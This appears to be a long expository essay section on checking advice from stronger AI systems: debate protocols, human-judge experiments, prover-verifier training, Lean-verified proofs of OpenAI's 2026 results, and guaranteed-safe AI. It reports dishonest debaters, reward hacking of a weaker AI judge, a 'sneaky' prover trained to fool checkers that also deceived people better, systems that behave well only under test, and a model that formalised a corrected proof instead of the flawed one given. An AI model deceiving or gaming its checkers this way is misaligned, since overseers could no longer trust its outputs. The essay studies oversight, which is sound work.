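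Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's training resembles such a debate, with the rules of the game as the judge. A novice could judge a debate about a Go move between two copies of AlphaZero by letting them finish the game and counting the score. But real players make mistakes, and two copies of KataGo might both overlook the capture of a ring of stones.

Most debates would be in words, because people can't play out a research plan the way they play out a chess move. In an example by Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it instead of listing everything about the two places, and a debater who changes the subject loses. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's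 objection, they would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

### Why ideal debate reaches PSPACE

A debate has the same form as the earlier statement of a chess win, with its alternating "there is" and "for every". Let q be the question, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on the statements, and H a final check that the judge can do quickly. Under perfect play, Alice wins if

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

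Alice chooses the odd-numbered statements and Bob the even-numbered ones. If neither makes a statement, the judge has to answer alone, and can solve the problems in P. If only Alice makes a statement, it serves as a certificate, and the judge can solve the problems in NP. Each further statement adds another "for every" or "there is" to the form of question the judge can answer. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem has this form, with a number of statements that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. A judge who can do only quick checks could therefore get the right answer to any PSPACE question from perfect debaters.

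Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000. If Alice says there are 78,499, she has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If those two figures add up to her total, at least one must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 splits they reach a single number that she has miscounted. The judge checks that her figures add up and tests whether that number is prime.

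This method works only if Bob knows the correct count for every range, which takes an enormous amount of computation when the numbers are very large. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Someone also has to state the question as a game between two opponents, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that few problems come in that form by default.

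Irving and colleagues therefore present the PSPACE result as an analogy. For real systems, their argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can test that claim. Debaters also need evidence they can't fake. For example, a debate about how a coin landed isn't useful if nobody can look at the coin.

In later theoretical results, the judge may need to read very little of the debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any question that debate can settle, the number of places in the transcript that a judge needs to inspect grows at most with the logarithm of the question's length. Lengthening the question from 1,000 symbols to a million would roughly double that number.

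Each check matters more when there are so few. Formal analyses of debate usually treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI adviser, allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and anyone using the method must supply both rates. Those rates may be hard to estimate from ordinary cases if a dishonest system steers the discussion towards claims that people misjudge.

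### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob can also fail to expose a false argument because he doesn't know where its mistake is. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right. If all of them have to be right, the argument's chance of being sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Yet a person who checks any one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

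Suppose exactly one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob can truthfully say that the argument contains a mistake, but the rules require him to name a step. If he guesses, he loses 999 debates out of 1,000, because the judge finds that the step he named is sound. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by siding with Bob whenever an argument is long, because honest long arguments would then fail too.

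Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with an example from the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. If the number is 8,633, Bob can name the range that contains 89. If it has hundreds of digits, a fast test can show him that it isn't prime but not what its factors are, so he doesn't know which range to challenge. Bob could show the judge the test instead, but other false arguments may have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in the experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

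An earlier proposal by some of the same researchers avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean fully documenting how and why every part works. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, but the method gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the mistake

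In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides that subclaim further, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge. If Bob's estimate is wrong, Alice gains points only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low, and she loses points if she got the direction wrong.

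This makes the argument with one bad step much less useful to Alice. Bob can consistently say that each of the 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be right and that the argument as a whole is certainly wrong, because he knows that exactly one step is bad but not which. If Alice picks a step at random, it is almost certainly sound, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. She gains almost nothing unless she can find the mistake herself. An honest Alice who knows that all her steps are right can do better by challenging Bob's estimate for the step he doubts most.

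But Bob can also use small doubts against a sound argument. If an argument needs all 1,000 steps to be right, a 0.1% doubt about each is enough for Bob to claim that the whole argument fails. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, stability requires that

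P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ, however the errors are related to each other.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. The favourable studies would lose their majority only if a quarter of them were wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that errors change the conclusion is at most 4%. For the chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. A forced win in chess is just as fragile, since one good reply refutes it.

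Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. The protocol allows these false rejections to protect the judge from obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

Even for stable arguments, the guarantees are limited. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's score low on average, but the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide a long argument into several stages. Each stage can weaken the training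 signal. With ρ = 4 and five stages, getting a useful signal might take about 1,000 debates.

Nobody knows how many of the arguments people care about are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if people make systematic errors in the final judgment or if debaters hide information in the subclaims. They leave experiments with language models to later work. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

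### Experiments with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read a science-fiction story defended different answers to a question about it. Most of these debaters belonged to a university debating team. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single person assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, a setup the researchers call consultancy.

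*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with language models as the debaters and consultants. Two later experiments used real-world topics instead of the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. Both recorded people's answers before and after they read a debate or questioned a consultant.

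| Experiment | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 debaters (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known developments (2026) | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

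Debate did better than consultancy in every row except the GPT-4 one, where the difference could have been due to chance. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 was poor at presenting evidence and defending wrong answers. When a consultant defended a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4, but only 60% of the time if it was a person. Khan and colleagues got better results from stronger models. In their tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

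Many of the remaining mistakes in the human debates looked avoidable. Michael and colleagues report that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Better debaters might fix the first problem, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

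Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so someone who believes everything it says will be right only half the time. A real adviser may be right 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues mention a study in which the strongest alternative to debate was giving the judge a separate argument for each answer. Part of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to their AI judges.

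### A hidden text is not the same as a gap in ability

The judges in the story experiments lacked only information. They could have answered the questions after reading the story, and a single genuine quotation from it might settle a dispute. The grandmaster who missed AlphaZero's queen retreat could see the whole board but couldn't judge the positions many moves later, and no quotation would have supplied that judgment.

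The design resembles some real situations, such as a manager relying on an adviser who has read thousands of documents the manager has no time to read. But Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger systems may differ from their judges in reasoning as well. They also think a dishonest debater could invent its own version of the story if the judge had no verified quotations. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the text, which suggests some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

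The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues is a better test because the researchers hid no text from the judges. In each debate, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made three short statements each. The researchers arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a wrong general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, which helps explain why they did worse than guessing before the debate.

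Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 right answers out of 92. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a rise. But guessing would have produced about 46 right answers, so it isn't clear that the judges ended up doing better than chance. The group with a consultant started about 10 points higher and ended 9 points lower. That final gap could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

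When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related question instead of the one debated, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. Letting people discuss a debate in small groups left accuracy at about 62%. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but they made up only 28% of the total.

People would have done better by copying an honest model. Five models that Carro and colleagues used as judges answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading a debate. That comparison is unfair to debate in one respect, since debate is meant to help people who can't assume that a model is honest. Debate had mixed effects on the models' own accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

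### Training systems to win over a weaker checker

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. A system that had learned to win debates honestly could later give its answers without a debate. This works only if the judge stays reliable while the debaters learn what convinces it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge decides the rewards, and reward hacking means earning them by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a Gemini model with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and used the known answers only to measure progress. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

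Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy was also steadier with the critic, which may matter more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

However, the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit stopped this, but it can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. It is unclear whether the limit would work for human judges, who may have different weaknesses.

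Prover-verifier training is meant to make the solutions themselves easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier learned from the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, and the helpful prover learned to write solutions that the verifier could check.

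Over the course of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Although the training had used only a small model as the checker, people with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But they became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The method needs training problems whose correct answers are known, so it can help with harder questions only if the model still writes clearly when answering them.

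A prover may also give less accurate solutions when a weak checker must be able to follow them than when it aims only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss the legibility tax. Similarly, in team chess, the engines that worked best with a weaker partner did badly when they had to play every move themselves.

The 2026 paper proposes using one model to solve the problem, without regard to whether anyone can follow the solution, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves detailed tests with people to later work. A faithful translation of a wrong solution is still wrong, so the checker must be able to find the error in the translated version.

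## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

In mathematics, the weaker checker can be a small computer program instead of a person or a language model. A proof assistant checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. In Lean, the proof assistant that OpenAI uses, a core program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results, or axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. One such rule allows the step from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". To apply it, the kernel only has to check that the two Ps match, which takes no mathematical judgment.

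Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, discuss a simple theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean it could look like this:

```
theorem never_negative (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
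```

The first two lines state that if a real number x is at least −1 (an assumption named h), then the expression is at least 0. The other three lines prove this by rewriting the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1), where neither factor can be negative. The words "ring" and "linarith" call programs that do routine algebra. Those programs may have bugs, and so may an AI system that writes a proof, but the kernel checks everything they produce. A person who understands the first two lines can therefore skip the rest, even if it is a million lines long.

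The adviser's honesty matters much less here than in chess. A deceptive adviser can choose what to prove, but it can't get a false step accepted unless the kernel has a bug. The kernel is small enough for experts to read, and other people have written separate programs that recheck the same proofs. In the terms used for sudokus, the proof is a certificate and the kernel is the verifier, so the method needs a proof of manageable length, which many claims about chess may not have.

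A person still has to read the definitions as well as the statement. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers also gives zero, because every operation has to return a value. A theorem that uses such a subtraction may be true for a reason its reader doesn't expect. Assumptions can hide problems too. If h had been the assumption that x was both above 1 and below 0, Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion, since no number meets that condition.

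Authors can also leave gaps, which Lean makes easy to find. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explains that a "sorry" count of zero means no step is left unproven. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem, which shows whether an author has added the desired conclusion as an axiom.

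### Two proofs that people couldn't fully check

The four-colour theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. Nobody could repeat that work by hand, so mathematicians had to trust the programs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq could check from start to finish. People then had to trust only Coq's kernel, which many other proofs also rely on, instead of programs written for this one.

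The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations. The journal published it anyway. In 2003 Hales started a project to formalise the proof. He and his colleagues finished eleven years later, in 2014, and confirmed that the proof was correct, as the referees had believed.

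### OpenAI's results in 2026

AI systems can now do much of that translation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it doesn't. The proof came from an unreleased system and included a version in Lean. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to formalise and verify it.

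NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that "the paper is not written for humans". The proof is much like the 549-move mate in the chess tablebase, where people know that the moves win but can't say why.

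On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, Lean had checked about 156 of them, and about 216 remained unchecked.

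OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

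These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because few people had read any of the manuscripts closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without Lean proofs, and he wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Knowing how often the model had produced a convincing but wrong proof would help people decide how far to trust its unchecked proofs.

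A Lean proof removes only one of the things that could be wrong with a result.

| Possible fault | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | The kernel rejects it | An expert has to notice |
| The theorem isn't the intended one | A person has to compare them | A person has to compare them |
| The written explanation is wrong | An expert has to read it | An expert has to read it |
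| The ideas came from earlier work | An expert has to recognise them | An expert has to recognise them |

The last fault had already come up in August, when OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing those papers.

### How much expert time the checking takes

Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a single proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his. If each of the 216 or so unchecked main results took two people ten days, checking them all would take 4,320 person-days, or about 20 working years for one person.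 Some results would take much less time, particularly if nobody rewrote them. But the people who could do this work are specialists in narrow fields, and they have other work to do.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and Lean had verified only one. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians start with results where they only needed to ask what the theorem meant and whether it was interesting.

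An AI critic may not save experts much time in auditing a result. A mathematician at Monash University, writing in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results. The reply described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That objection might be correct, but it doesn't identify a faulty step for the mathematician to check, so an expert would still have to do the audit.

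Checking an AI's proof takes a lot of work even when experts already have a correct proof of the same theorem. *First Proof* (2026) set out ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. The answers were posted in encrypted form and released a week later. Howlett reported on the attempts in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026). OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. An AI may prove a theorem in a completely different way from the mathematician, so having the mathematician's proof doesn't show whether the AI's proof is correct.

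The organisers did not grade that first batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second, in which they tested four AI systems on ten new problems and two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' verdicts to test automatic checkers, but left out one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors.

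Human mathematics contains errors too. In a forum exchange, Buzzard, Van de Velde and Stephan (2026) discussed a 1984 paper with more than 100 citations, whose surviving author had since announced that the proofs in its last section were incomplete. Buzzard asked whose job it was to find out which later results were affected, and Van de Velde feared the answer was "nobody". OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts may be no less reliable than ordinary papers, but they arrived much faster than people could read them.

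### A correct proof of something else

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to turn this argument into Lean code. It returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

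Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma, a smaller result used on the way to the main one, bounds a function and its first m derivatives in terms of another function. In the paper, the bound uses m + 4 derivatives of the other function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it needs more information to reach the same conclusion. The Lean proof is correct, but it proves a weaker lemma than the one in the paper, which Lean hasn't checked. They also found a later estimate where the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

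They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the evidence for the theorem is still strong, but the 166-page paper people are trying to learn from needs ordinary refereeing.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because a program would have to resolve every ambiguity in the text. Like Rice's theorem, their claim is about a method that must work in every case. A mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

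A mismatch in the main theorem would matter more. The version of the prize problem in which the flow breaks down allows an outside force on the fluid, but the force has to stay smooth. If the formal statement let the force become infinite, it might be easy to prove and would not solve the prize problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September from anyone outside OpenAI that the formal statements matched the official ones. According to Báo Gia Lai's *OpenAI công bố lời giải AI cho bài toán Navier–Stokes*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, waits for a solution to be published and then at least two more years for mathematicians to widely accept it.

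Outsiders can't yet make that comparison for OpenAI's next claim. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a mathematically exact sense. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

In software, a proof can be correct about an idealised computer and wrong about the real one. Binary search looks up an item in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item and repeating. Jon Bentley gave a version with a proof of correctness in his book *Programming Pearls*. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that both versions had the same bug. They found the middle by computing

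(low + high) / 2.

The proof holds if integers can be as large as necessary. But the programs used integers that go up to 2,147,483,647 and then wrap around to negative numbers. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.6 billion, the computer gets a sum of about −1.5 billion, halves it, and looks for an item at position −747 million. The bug went unnoticed in Java for about nine years because few people searched lists that long. Computing the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids it.

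Bentley's proof was done by hand, but a proof assistant would have accepted the same reasoning about unlimited integers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong results. The bugs arose because, as in Bentley's case, the real systems violated assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly at the interfaces between verified and unverified code.

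People can narrow this gap by testing the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Trying the specification on a few absurd programs like this would show that it must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Two people could also write the specification separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent, but this would not catch a mistake they both made, such as the same wrong assumption about integers.

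### Proving that an AI system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. In this design, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system satisfies the specification in that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing an unacceptable outcome.

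A proof covers every case the model allows, including cases too rare to turn up in tests. Tests can also mislead people, because a system that behaves well only during testing could pass any number of them. Even untrusted AI systems could do most of the work of writing the models and proofs, because the verifier would reject a bad proof. People would have to understand the model and the specification, but not the reasoning of the system that proposed a plan.

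The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model matches the world. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, and in the model its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then at most 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres, and a computer can verify a proof that the robot never hits anyone who stays at least that far away. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second. The robot would then need 2 metres to stop, and it could hurt someone even though the proof contains no mistake.

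Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm while the model holds, and δ the chance that the world does something the model rules out. Harm has to happen in one of those two situations, so

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a better proof that cut ε to one in a billion would hardly change it. People can estimate δ only from observation, so the estimate has the same sampling limits that the proof was supposed to avoid.

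But a model doesn't have to be exact. If engineers allow for any braking strength from 1 to 6, the proof will also cover wet floors, provided the robot keeps 2 metres away from people or slows down. The robot could also measure its braking strength and stop if it falls outside that range. Both methods work well for machines whose surroundings engineers can measure and control. They make δ smaller but slow the robot down.

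These answers are weaker for a superhuman system that chooses among a huge number of plans. Even without intending harm, a system that searches for plans that achieve a goal and pass the proof may find the ones that pass only because the model is wrong. The program that attacked KataGo similarly found rings of stones that hardly ever occur in ordinary games.

The specification is also much harder to write outside engineering. "Don't manipulate voters" is harder to state exactly than "stay 2 metres away from people", because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. For a policy such as a minimum-wage rise, the only way to find out whether the world model was right might be to raise the wage and wait several years.

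## How can advice be tested when its results take years?

Suppose an AI system proposes a new drug for a chronic lung infection. The proposal contains many claims, and people can check some of them long before anyone knows whether the drug works.

| Claim | How people could check it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies found that the bacterium needs a certain enzyme | Read the studies | Days |
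| The drug blocks that enzyme | Test it in a laboratory | Weeks |
| Patients who take the drug for two years have fewer attacks than patients who take a placebo | Run a randomised trial | Several years |
| Long use doesn't damage the liver | Follow patients after the trial | Ten years or more |
| The bacteria won't become resistant when a million people take the drug | Watch for resistance during wide use | Unknown |
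| The drug is a better use of money than research on a vaccine | Compare forecasts for both | Perhaps never |

Success on an early row is weak evidence of success on later ones, since many drugs kill bacteria in a dish but fail in patients. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a well-tested claim can make an untested claim beside it look more credible than it is. For example, an AI system might support a diagnosis by pointing to a real shadow on a chest X-ray and still name the wrong disease. People can also inspect the reasons behind a forecast of a trial's outcome, but they can't check the forecast itself until the trial has a result.

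### Recording predictions in advance

Before a drug trial starts, researchers can publish which outcome will decide whether the drug works and how they will analyse it. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the best one. If the drug does nothing and each outcome has an independent 5% chance of looking like a success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An AI system makes this problem worse because it can run thousands of analyses and write a plausible explanation for whichever one succeeds.

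Predictions can also test a theory, provided they would probably fail if the theory were wrong. Suppose doctors think there is a 20% chance that the AI's account of the infection is right. The account implies that patients with a certain gene will respond much better to the drug. If that pattern has an 80% chance of appearing when the account is right and a 10% chance when it is wrong, seeing it should raise the doctors' confidence to 67%. If the pattern had a 70% chance of appearing even when the account is wrong, seeing it should raise their confidence only to 22%.

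Recording predictions doesn't protect against harms that nobody thought to measure. It also helps less if researchers can record a hundred and publicise only the one that came true, so they need to put all of them in the same public register.

### Repeating the experiment

A second trial by a different team can catch results that were due to luck, fraud or one laboratory's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed drugs work, and 80% of those pass a trial, along with 5% of the useless ones. Then 125 drugs pass, and 45 of them (36%) are useless. If those 125 go through a second, independent trial, 64 good drugs and about two useless ones pass. But if both teams measured symptoms with the same faulty questionnaire, most of the useless drugs that passed the first trial might also pass the second.

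Other people can repeat AI-produced research only if they get the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code. Only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check that their findings were new. AI systems can finish research tasks, but outsiders often can't check the resulting claims, a problem the survey calls the verification gap. The figures are approximate. A second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on 90% of the judgments about released materials but only 60% of those about novelty checks.

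Nine of the systems used the results of one step to choose the next. Only one, a materials laboratory that predates language-model agents, demonstrably used an outside measurement to make that choice. Most of the others relied on an internal score or a benchmark, which can keep improving even when the scientific claim behind it is wrong.

Physical measurements have limits too. The survey describes robotic laboratories that make thin films and measure how well they conduct electricity. A measurement can show that one film conducts well, but not that the theory behind it holds for materials outside the range tested. Similarly, a laboratory test of the lung drug confirms that the drug blocks the enzyme, but not that doing so helps patients.

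### Testing on data the system has not seen

An AI system may seem to predict results that it has memorised. If it found the lung drug by studying the records of 10,000 patients, researchers should test its predictions on different patients, preferably from other hospitals and later years. This can reveal patterns that appeared in the first set by accident, but not errors that affect both sets. For example, if hospitals record attacks only when patients come back, both sets will leave out patients who died at home.

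It can be hard to know what an AI system has seen, as a recent dispute in biology shows. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified an unusual system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, that might lead to a new gene-editing tool. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents spent roughly 21 hours searching more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claimed that the pattern was new.

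Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their work but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

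The dispute matters more for judging Claude's ability than the finding, since biologists can look for the pattern in the DNA themselves. The two results support each other if Claude found the pattern independently, but their agreement adds no evidence if Claude learned it from Mestre, as with Goldman's guru and his followers.

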